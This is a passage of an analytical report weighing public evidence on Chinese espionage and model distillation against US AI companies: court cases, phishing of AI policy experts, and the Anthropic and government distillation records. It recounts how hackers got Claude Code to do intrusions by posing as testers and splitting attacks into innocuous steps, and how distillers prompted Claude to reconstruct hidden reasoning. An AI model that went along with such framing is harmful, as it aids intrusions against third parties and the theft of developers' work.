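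Politics may also affect which cases prosecutors bring. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. His remark was not a finding, and he indicated at the same hearing that he was unlikely to dismiss the charges. In June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported. But earlier complaints of bias against scientists of Chinese descent are a reason to take his suspicion seriously.

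This kind of selection could badly distort how common thefts for Chinese companies appear. If, to use invented numbers, engineers committed 100 thefts for American rivals and 20 for Chinese companies, and prosecutors brought charges in 2 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second, there would be two American cases and five Chinese ones. Chinese companies would then account for 71 per cent of the prosecutions but only 17 per cent of the thefts.

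Prosecutions could also understate China's share of thefts. American police cannot arrest a thief who reaches China, and Ding was a day away from leaving. Professional spies are presumably harder to catch than an engineer who pitches his start-up at a public event. Intelligence agencies may also prefer watching a suspect to revealing their sources in court. Court records therefore cannot show whether China's real share of thefts is larger or smaller than its share of prosecutions.

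### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who joined OpenAI in July 2025, has pleaded not guilty to intercepting private conversations there. Prosecutors allege that in late September 2026 he hid a small recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the recorder two days later, examined it, identified a suspect and went to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. Security footage shows Alfozan in the room, apparently looking behind the television. Agents arrested him in early October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

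Senior officials quickly treated the case as a matter of national security. FBI director Kash Patel said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Prosecutors said in a court filing, described in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. He had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh, and a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and baby to fly out. His lawyer replied that he had an interview for US citizenship in November. Prosecutors left the motive open, saying he might have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody as a flight risk.

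A month later, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or an agent of another government. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said on 24 November, as he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings.

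A prosecutor also told Tse that Alfozan's computer held trade secret material. This need not contradict the earlier statement, because an engineer may hold such material for his job. Alfozan faces only one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

The only Chinese element in the public evidence is the recorder, which a company in China made, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Where the device was made does not show who planted it or why. If prosecutors prove their case, they will have shown that an employee secretly recorded confidential meetings at a frontier developer. That would strengthen the general warning about insiders but would not add to the evidence on China.

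### The allegation about Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal published allegations that Alice Huang, a businesswoman, had worked for Chinese intelligence. She had also had a relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to whom she is not related. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang officially called to Congress*, the allegations came from unnamed US intelligence officials. Nvidia makes many of the chips that frontier developers depend on, though it is not a frontier developer itself. Alice Huang was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed of sending restricted chips to China.

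Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang summoned to Congress over affair* (2026) reports that the chairs of three House committees asked Huang to explain his dealings with the woman involved and Nvidia's defences against espionage. It reports that Huang admitted the affair and resigned, but that the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened. According to the article, the board had opened its own inquiry, while stating that it had no reason to believe Nvidia's secrets or national security were compromised.

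US intelligence officials then gave congressional staff a more cautious account than the first reports. They said that since at least spring 2025, Alice Huang had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. The ministry may have watched her and sought information from her after the affair began. But the officials had no indication so far that it had specifically assigned her to collect information on Jensen Huang, or that she had passed on anything of significant value.

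CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* attributes this account to people familiar with the briefing. The officials acknowledged gaps in what they knew, and they did not show the staff a classified memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio that summarised the intelligence, including intercepted communications. Contact with an intelligence officer is a reason to investigate someone, but it doesn't prove they agreed to spy. CBS News notes that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services when asked.

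In a written statement on 1 December, before a closed interview with two House committees, Jensen Huang said he did not believe that he had given her "sensitive or confidential information" or that she was a spy. He also said the US government had never formally warned him about her. He could be sincere and still be wrong, since a competent spy would have hidden her purpose, and he might misjudge what was useful to her.

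Trump called the statement very truthful. He owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's Huang denies sharing secrets with suspected China spy* (2026). Jensen Huang was due to testify in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

China denies that Alice Huang was a spy. Megaspeed denies breaking US export law and says she left the company in 2025. The administration assured Nvidia that Jensen Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation, but gave no such assurance about Alice Huang. The allegation that she was a spy rests on intelligence that the public cannot examine. Investigators could trace the machines Megaspeed bought to establish whether it diverted chips, but proof of smuggling would not show that she had spied on Nvidia.

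## What reports of hacking and recruitment attempts show

Security companies and government agencies report far more attempted espionage than reaches court. Their reports show that China-linked hackers often attack American technology companies and that strangers have approached AI staff in suspicious ways, but not that China has stolen a frontier model's weights.

A year ago, Bengio and colleagues found that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed, and this is probably still true for frontier developers. For an investigation into spying on American technology companies, published in December 2026, New York Times reporters read court documents and interviewed more than 20 former law enforcement officials, tech employees and security experts. The cases they found, as summarised by the Italian news site Key4biz, include stolen files on Google's data centres and the recorder at OpenAI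 but no stolen weights. Reporters with those sources would probably have made a stolen frontier model their main story. They could still have missed a theft that nobody detected, or one that a company kept quiet about, as OpenAI did with its 2023 breach.

Companies outside the frontier have had AI models stolen. Infosecurity Magazine reports that extortion gangs stole AI models and source code from firms in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, media and entertainment in the second quarter of 2026. The magazine does not name a frontier developer among the victims or link the gangs to China.

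### What the main counts cover

The most widely quoted figure comes from the American security company CrowdStrike (2026), which attributed to China-linked groups more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026. The sector includes hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting, according to TechInformed (2026). AI labs are a very small part of it, so the figure could be just as high if the hackers had never attacked one.

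Hackers often break into technology companies to reach someone else. One of the Chinese groups on CrowdStrike's list targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that may give access to government communications. Another tried likely passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, most of them American. On AI, CrowdStrike says in its summary only that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China, but its press release has a much stronger headline, "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build".

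The 58 per cent is also a share of state-sponsored intrusions, not of all intrusions. Criminals carried out 65 per cent of "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector, in which a person works inside the victim's network instead of relying on malware alone. A single North Korean group, which gets its members hired as remote IT workers, carried out 47 per cent of the state-sponsored hands-on-keyboard operations. China-linked groups therefore carried out at most 53 per cent of them, so the 58 per cent must count something else, even though CrowdStrike's podcast calls it a share of "interactive intrusions", which normally means hands-on-keyboard operations. If states carried out at most 35 per cent of all hands-on-keyboard operations, China-linked groups carried out at most 0.53 × 0.35, or about 19 per cent.

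The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security at companies that do classified work for the US government. In the 2025 fiscal year, it identified about 2,900 incidents in which a foreign party sought sensitive information or technology from a company or university with a security clearance. That was roughly 190 more than the year before, an increase of about 7 per cent, according to Key4biz. The count includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, from any foreign country and involving any kind of technology, but it would include attempts against an AI lab only if the lab held a clearance. The increase could mean that spies tried more often, or that companies reported more of what they noticed.

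Google's analysts gave no total, but they wrote in September 2026 that hackers were "increasingly targeting AI assets", CNN reported. These assets include cloud computing quotas, which thieves can use to run their own programs at someone else's expense, so some of the hackers were not after secrets. Google's main Chinese example is UNC6508, the group that searched medical and other research institutions for work on AI. It kept access to some of their networks for more than a year, according to eSecurity Planet.

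Infosecurity Magazine's account of Google's findings says that the targeting went beyond AI labs, which implies that hackers targeted labs too, but it does not name a lab or an attacker. The account is compatible with Google's February report of no direct attacks on frontier models by state-type groups, because a hacker can steal a hospital's AI research without attacking a frontier model.

### Approaches to staff

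In early 2026, a woman struck up a conversation with an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She said she came from a town near his California hometown and loved climbing as much as he did. He turned down her invitation to dinner, but ran into her again near his hotel the next day and reported her. Google's security team later told him she was very probably a spy.

A member of that team told the New York Times that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses friendship or seduction to obtain secrets, had almost doubled in a year, and that many were aimed at AI staff. This increase is hard to interpret without the number of cases, since going from two to four would be a doubling. Staff also report more incidents once their employer has told them what to look for. Key4biz's summary does not name the country the woman at the gym worked for, and it lists Russia, the Gulf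 states and business competitors, as well as China, among those spying on American technology companies.

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began advising employees to be careful when talking to strangers at industry events and to avoid drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed keeping single men away from international conferences. OpenAI was openly warning its staff about spies by then, regardless of what one of its HR employees had said in 2023. The advice concerns strangers in general, so employees can follow it without suspecting Chinese colleagues.

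Much less evidence supports earlier stories about Chinese "sex warfare" in Silicon Valley. NDTV's *Spy Who Married A Techie* relays the experiences of James Mulvenon, whose firm advises American companies that invest in China. Mulvenon said he was receiving large numbers of LinkedIn requests from "the same type of attractive young Chinese woman". He also said that two Chinese women with detailed information about a business conference in Virginia had tried to enter it, and that "We didn't let them in".

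The article gives no evidence that any of these women worked for an intelligence service. Fraudsters use attractive LinkedIn profiles too, and people who turn up at a conference usually know something about it. The article's example of a spy who married her target is Russian. Treating youth, looks and Chinese ethnicity as warning signs would cast suspicion on many innocent women and miss spies who didn't fit that description. The Google engineer had a better reason to be suspicious, because a stranger whose background closely matched his own had turned up twice in two days.

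Some approaches are much cruder. US prosecutors have charged Igor D'iu, a Russian national, with acting as an agent of the Russian government while stalking employees of a Palo Alto technology and defence company that helps Ukraine. He allegedly went to a coffee shop near the office, worked out which customers were employees and photographed their laptop screens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). Any country could use the same method on AI researchers who work in cafés. Spies can also use job offers as a pretext, since applicants expect to talk about their current work. The FBI seized fake recruiting websites in June 2026.

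*Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes how TA419, a China-aligned hacking group, posed as well-known people to break into the accounts of American AI policy experts. In February 2026 the group pretended to be a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

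The first email contained no malicious link, so security filters had little to catch. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that if the target replied, TA419 sent a link to an imitation of Microsoft's OneDrive file-sharing service, with a fake login window. The window passed the victim's password and one-time code to Microsoft's real servers, so the login worked as usual. The hackers' software then captured the session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a user logged in, which let them open the account themselves.

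The campaign targeted fewer than ten people. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official, who told Reuters that the email felt "slightly, nebulously off". He found out it was fake by asking others in the field. Proofpoint thought the choice of targets suggested an interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone", according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. The hackers used Anthropic's name as bait, but the person they were trying to hack worked elsewhere. The campaign is therefore better evidence that China wants to know what Washington will do about AI than that it is stealing from the labs.

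In 2024 Proofpoint found an earlier campaign in which a China-linked group, UNK_SweetSpecter, targeted people who worked on generative AI, including OpenAI employees, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. This is direct evidence that China-linked hackers have tried to hack a frontier developer's staff, but it doesn't show that they succeeded.

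### Spying with AI tools

Much of the news about Chinese hackers and AI is about hackers using AI models to spy on other organisations, rather than spying on AI developers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (BNO News, *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks*, 2025).

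The hackers told Claude that they were testing security on the targets' behalf and split the attack into small steps that looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people approved a handful of important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords. As many as four of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic blocked the accounts, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*.

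Anthropic supplied the tool in this case and was not the victim. The hackers needed only accounts, not the model's weights. Anthropic did not name the technology companies the hackers attacked, so outsiders cannot tell whether any was an AI lab. But the case shows why hackers might prefer a stolen copy of the model, since Anthropic could watch these accounts and shut them down.

Google has seen Chinese groups try similar things with less success. One used Google's Gemini model to design an automated hacking system, but was still trying to build it when Google disabled its accounts and other assets. Another asked Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write attack code and deceptive emails. As of September 2026, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

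On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several government agencies. Reuters' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says the suspected breaches included networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The CIA system was unclassified and analysed publicly available information, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. The New York Times linked Artex to suspected intrusions into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Investigators have not yet established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

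If the officials are right about who was responsible, these breaches show that China-linked hackers can get into networks that the US government has strong reasons to protect, but they are not evidence of theft from AI companies. The risk to a lab depends partly on how promptly it fixes known flaws, because Artex works by bombarding targets with attempts to exploit those left unfixed.

### How investigators decide who was responsible

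There is little public evidence that China was behind the December breaches. The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November, but did not mention Chinese involvement in the breaches or publicly connect the tool to them. Microsoft found a China-aligned group using Artex against hundreds of organisations, but by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, so many others could have been using it. A Chinese engineer wrote Artex to help organisations defend themselves, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. The tool's Chinese origin does not show who carried out the breaches, just as the Chinese origin of the recorder at OpenAI does not show who planted it. The officials may have better evidence they have not published.

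Proofpoint linked TA419 to China by its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets, the same kinds of clue that Google used for UNC6508. Any one of these can mislead, because hackers can copy malware and rent servers in other countries, and more than one government may be interested in the same people. The clues are more convincing when they all point to the same country, especially if the group has used the same servers and tools for years.

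Using a group's targets to identify it can also make the reasoning circular. If analysts call a group Chinese partly because it pursues AI experts, they cannot then use the group as independent proof that China pursues AI experts. The malware and servers must be enough to link the group to China without considering its targets.

Even a sound attribution to China may leave the government's role unclear. "China-aligned" is a weaker description than "state-sponsored". *Tall Tales* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes China-aligned hackers who seem only to break into email accounts. Citizen Lab thinks this narrow focus may mean they are contractors. A contractor could be following a ministry's orders, or collecting material in the hope of selling it to one.

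Each security company uses its own names for hacking groups, which makes it hard to compare their figures. Paganini (2025), in *China-linked APT41 targets government, think tanks, and academics*, lists 16 other names for a single group, so adding up several companies' lists could count it many times. APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", usually means a state-backed or state-aligned group, while UNC is a temporary label that Google uses, as TechInformed explains. Google is therefore still trying to identify the group it calls UNC6508.

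Totals also depend on what a company counts. It could count the group that tried passwords at more than 340 organisations as one campaign or as more than 340 attempted intrusions. Security companies know most about attacks on their own customers, who may not be typical, and they sell more protection when the threat looks large. This does not mean that their findings are false, but CrowdStrike's 58 per cent covers only the intrusions it observed and could attribute, and nobody knows how closely these resemble the rest.

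China's government denies all of these allegations. After the report on the December breaches, its embassy in Washington said that China "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities" and called for new international rules. Beijing would deny involvement whether or not it was responsible, so its denials are weak evidence either way. President Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and seemed to take Chinese spying for granted.

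Chinese officials also complain that their accusers offer no proof. In December 2025, US and Canadian agencies accused Chinese state-backed hackers of planting malware called Brickstorm in government and IT networks and keeping access to one victim for about 17 months. The agencies published a technical analysis of eight samples, which lets other experts check how the malware works, though not who ordered its use. An embassy spokesperson still replied that the agencies had not "presented any factual evidence", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say* (2025). The complaint is fairer in other cases. Anthropic did not name the organisations that hackers used Claude to attack, and Proofpoint would not identify TA419's targets, so outsiders have to take much of both accounts on trust.

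## Copying models through their outputs: the distillation records

A company that distils another developer's model usually has to send requests to that developer's servers. Developers log these requests, so they have been able to publish how many they traced to each Chinese company.

### How distillation works

The distiller starts by choosing prompts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that this lets the distiller target particular skills. A company that wants a better programming model might send thousands of programming tasks to a stronger model, the teacher, and save the replies.

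The most valuable replies contain the teacher's reasoning, the steps it writes before its final answer. American developers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary, so distillers look for ways around the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another company that told Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into various languages.

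Next, the distiller filters the replies to remove errors and duplicates, sometimes using the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. The student predicts each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training software adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher used more probable. After enough examples, the student gives replies similar to the teacher's, even to prompts that were not in its training data.

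In the original, more precise form of distillation, the student learned the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. A customer of a commercial model normally sees only the token the model chose. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services do not expose enough information for the original method.

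Developers then usually use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and a grader rewards successful attempts. The teacher can be the grader, and Anthropic said DeepSeek used Claude this way.

The student acquires some of the teacher's skills, mainly on tasks like those in the examples. It does not acquire the teacher's weights, because the replies are only text, and many different sets of weights could produce the same text. The replies also don't reveal how the developer trained the teacher, what data it used or which experiments failed. A distiller therefore has to collect new replies whenever the developer releases a better model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

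Small models trained on a larger model's outputs are poor copies of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with models trained on its outputs. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion weights trained this way scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

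On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it through networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

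Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill. To identify the companies, it compared internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request. It traced some accounts to DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with the company's published product plans. Other firms in the industry had seen some of the same activity on their systems.

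Attributions of hacking sometimes rest on a guess about motive, and evidence that leads to individual employees is stronger than that. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders cannot check the match to those employees.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, about four-fifths of the three companies' total. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for just over 150,000, or less than 1 per cent.

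By September the numbers were much larger, and Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, but over periods of different lengths, so the daily averages below allow a fairer comparison. For these averages, "May to July" is assumed to mean three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
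| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

In June, Anthropic had told American lawmakers that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Lawfare reported. The later total is five times larger for a partly overlapping period. Either Alibaba's use grew quickly or Anthropic got better at finding it.

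Some of these exchanges began as requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own users. Anthropic found that the two companies secretly forwarded the requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's replies and saved replies for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

The other two companies on Anthropic's list were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. A company that buys old conversations never has to contact the developer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that developers may find it simple enough to stop direct requests, but that purchases of conversations are much harder to stop.

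In a memo dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI made similar accusations to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to hide the source of their requests. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes another passage, in which OpenAI said Chinese companies had progressed from copying reasoning to combining generated data with large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

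When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI did not accuse Moonshot of wide-scale distillation until 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

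### What the US government alleged

On 23 April 2026, the White House science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memo appeared a few weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department also sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar reported that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February.

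The advisory that the NSA, FBI and CISA published on 8 September added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

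The advisory is only partly independent of the companies' reports. The agencies repeated details that Anthropic had published in February, including MiniMax's 24-hour switch to a new model. But they also named StepFun, which is not among Anthropic's seven, and described the use of Google's and xAI's models, so they must have had other sources.

The release dates also limit what the advisory can establish about DeepSeek's breakthrough. SecureWorld reports that the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models. Many of the American models on the agencies' list, including GPT-5, came out months after R1's release in January 2025. Answers from those models can only have helped later versions, so any help with the original R1 must have come from earlier American models.

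### How much of China's progress it explains

The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy, as quoted in Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*. This could mean that the companies distil constantly, which the usage records support, or that they could not build competitive models otherwise, which independent specialists mostly doubt.

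Lambert assumed each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training but did not consider it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

Reinforcement learning is one reason for his doubts. A student model has to learn from its own attempts at a problem, and producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra makes the same argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), saying that distilled examples mainly give a model a head start before reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that it could train a reasoning model without such examples, though less efficiently.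 The researcher admits that Zyphra distils other companies' models too, because it is far cheaper than paying human experts. This gives the researcher direct knowledge of the technique and a reason to defend it.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in April that distillation might let a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. That probably isn't enough to close the gap with Anthropic, which in 2025 spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI called its evidence patchy, partly because the apparent savings varied so much between tests. They were more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test, but only several-fold on a set of hard science questions.

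These estimates predate Anthropic's September figures. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so Lambert's word "negligible" no longer fits. On his assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But more data does not bring a proportionate gain. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Chinese companies used many of their exchanges to clean data or grade answers.

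CNAS makes the best case for a larger effect. It argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation did not help them. It adds that China has fewer firms selling expert-written training data, so Chinese developers may depend more on American models for such data. These arguments show that distillation is useful but not that it is indispensable, since a company may rely heavily on the cheapest source of data even when it could manage with a more expensive one.

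CNAS also overstates how the tokens taken in the February campaigns compare with R1's fine-tuning data, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens. It says that the tokens taken, even divided among the three companies, exceed that data "by orders of magnitude". Dividing Lambert's total equally would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek's actual share would be under 4 billion, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

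The finished models add little evidence about how much distillation helped. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on popular tests but did much worse on hacking and mathematics, which could be a sign of distillation, according to The Decoder. It could equally mean that Moonshot concentrated on the skills customers pay for. Moonshot also says its new architecture gets 2.5 times more intelligence from the same computing power. Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

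Most likely, distillation saves Chinese companies a great deal of time and computing power, while they still do much of the work of building a competitive model themselves. Anthropic's defences may provide new evidence. In October the company said they had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If distillation is indispensable, the Chinese companies should start to fall behind, unless they can replace Claude with other American models or purchased conversations.

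### Whether it is theft

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that it was "not inherently nefarious", since AI companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models and academics use it in research. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger ones. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5's weights, which gave Thinking Machines a legal way to use the model.

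The complaint is that the Chinese companies had no permission and lied to get access. Anthropic's terms forbid what they did, but breaking a contract is not normally theft. The resellers' methods are worse. Anthropic says they opened accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and used login keys stolen from legitimate customers. Whoever stole the cards and keys committed theft in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't settle whether the model's answers were stolen.

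It is unclear whether copying a model through its outputs violates trade secret law. The law protects information that the owner has tried to keep secret, but Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public. Claude's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because the company encrypts or summarises it. US law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but it doesn't let them acquire one by misrepresentation, so the fake accounts would matter in court. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether outputs extracted on this scale are trade secrets, and suggests that laws against unauthorised computer access may fit better.

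Many critics reply that American labs are in no position to complain. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion after a judge found that it had illegally downloaded millions of books, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. The Zyphra researcher adds that American labs "distil" human experts by paying them to write down their reasoning. That comparison is weaker, because the experts agreed to the work and were paid for it, unlike the writers whose books were downloaded. The downloads are a fair reason to doubt the labs' moral authority, but they do not justify someone else's use of a stolen credit card.

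Beijing has made a similar complaint. The Chinese embassy called the claim in the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and the commerce ministry later called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound". In July, Liu Bin, a foreign ministry official, played down distillation without denying it. He said that some countries placed too much emphasis on it, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*.

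The state-run Global Times makes the charge of double standards most clearly. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder", meaning to deny others a method that the leaders use themselves. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. He is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic also says, but this does not answer the more specific allegation that Chinese companies used thousands of fake accounts.

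### Whether it is state espionage

The agencies inferred that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns but, as SecureWorld points out, presented no direct evidence that the state directed them. CyberScoop went further, reporting that the scale of the activity indicated that distillation was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, although the passage it quoted from the agencies was about the companies' own strategy.

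The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, found that researchers affiliated with the Chinese military and defence industry had written much of the published Chinese work on distilling models without detection. Their papers show that parts of the state are studying the technique, but not that they told Alibaba or MiniMax to use it. CNAS thinks the similar methods in the February campaigns may indicate coordination. Shared suppliers would explain the similarity just as well, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the same fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used.

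The forwarded customer requests are evidence against close state control. Anthropic says one Moonshot user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. Moonshot passed the data to Claude, and so to an American company. DeepSeek did the same with requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force. An intelligence service supervising these operations would hardly have allowed that, though officials could still have known in general terms that the companies were distilling American models.

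On the public evidence, these campaigns are commercial copying through fraud, which the Chinese government probably knew about and did not stop. Prosecutors could charge economic espionage without proving state direction, but they would have to prove that the models' answers were trade secrets. Ding's acquittal also shows that the required intent is hard to prove against someone who mainly wanted to make money. The US government could still sanction the companies without proving espionage.

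Distillation also requires no help from inside the American lab. The researchers Anthropic traced worked for DeepSeek and reached Claude as customers do, by sending it requests. The 16 million exchanges could have taken place in the same way even if Anthropic had employed no Chinese nationals. A customer's apparent location is also weak evidence of who controls an account, since most of the 5,380 accounts in one network that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

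## How well the companies are protected

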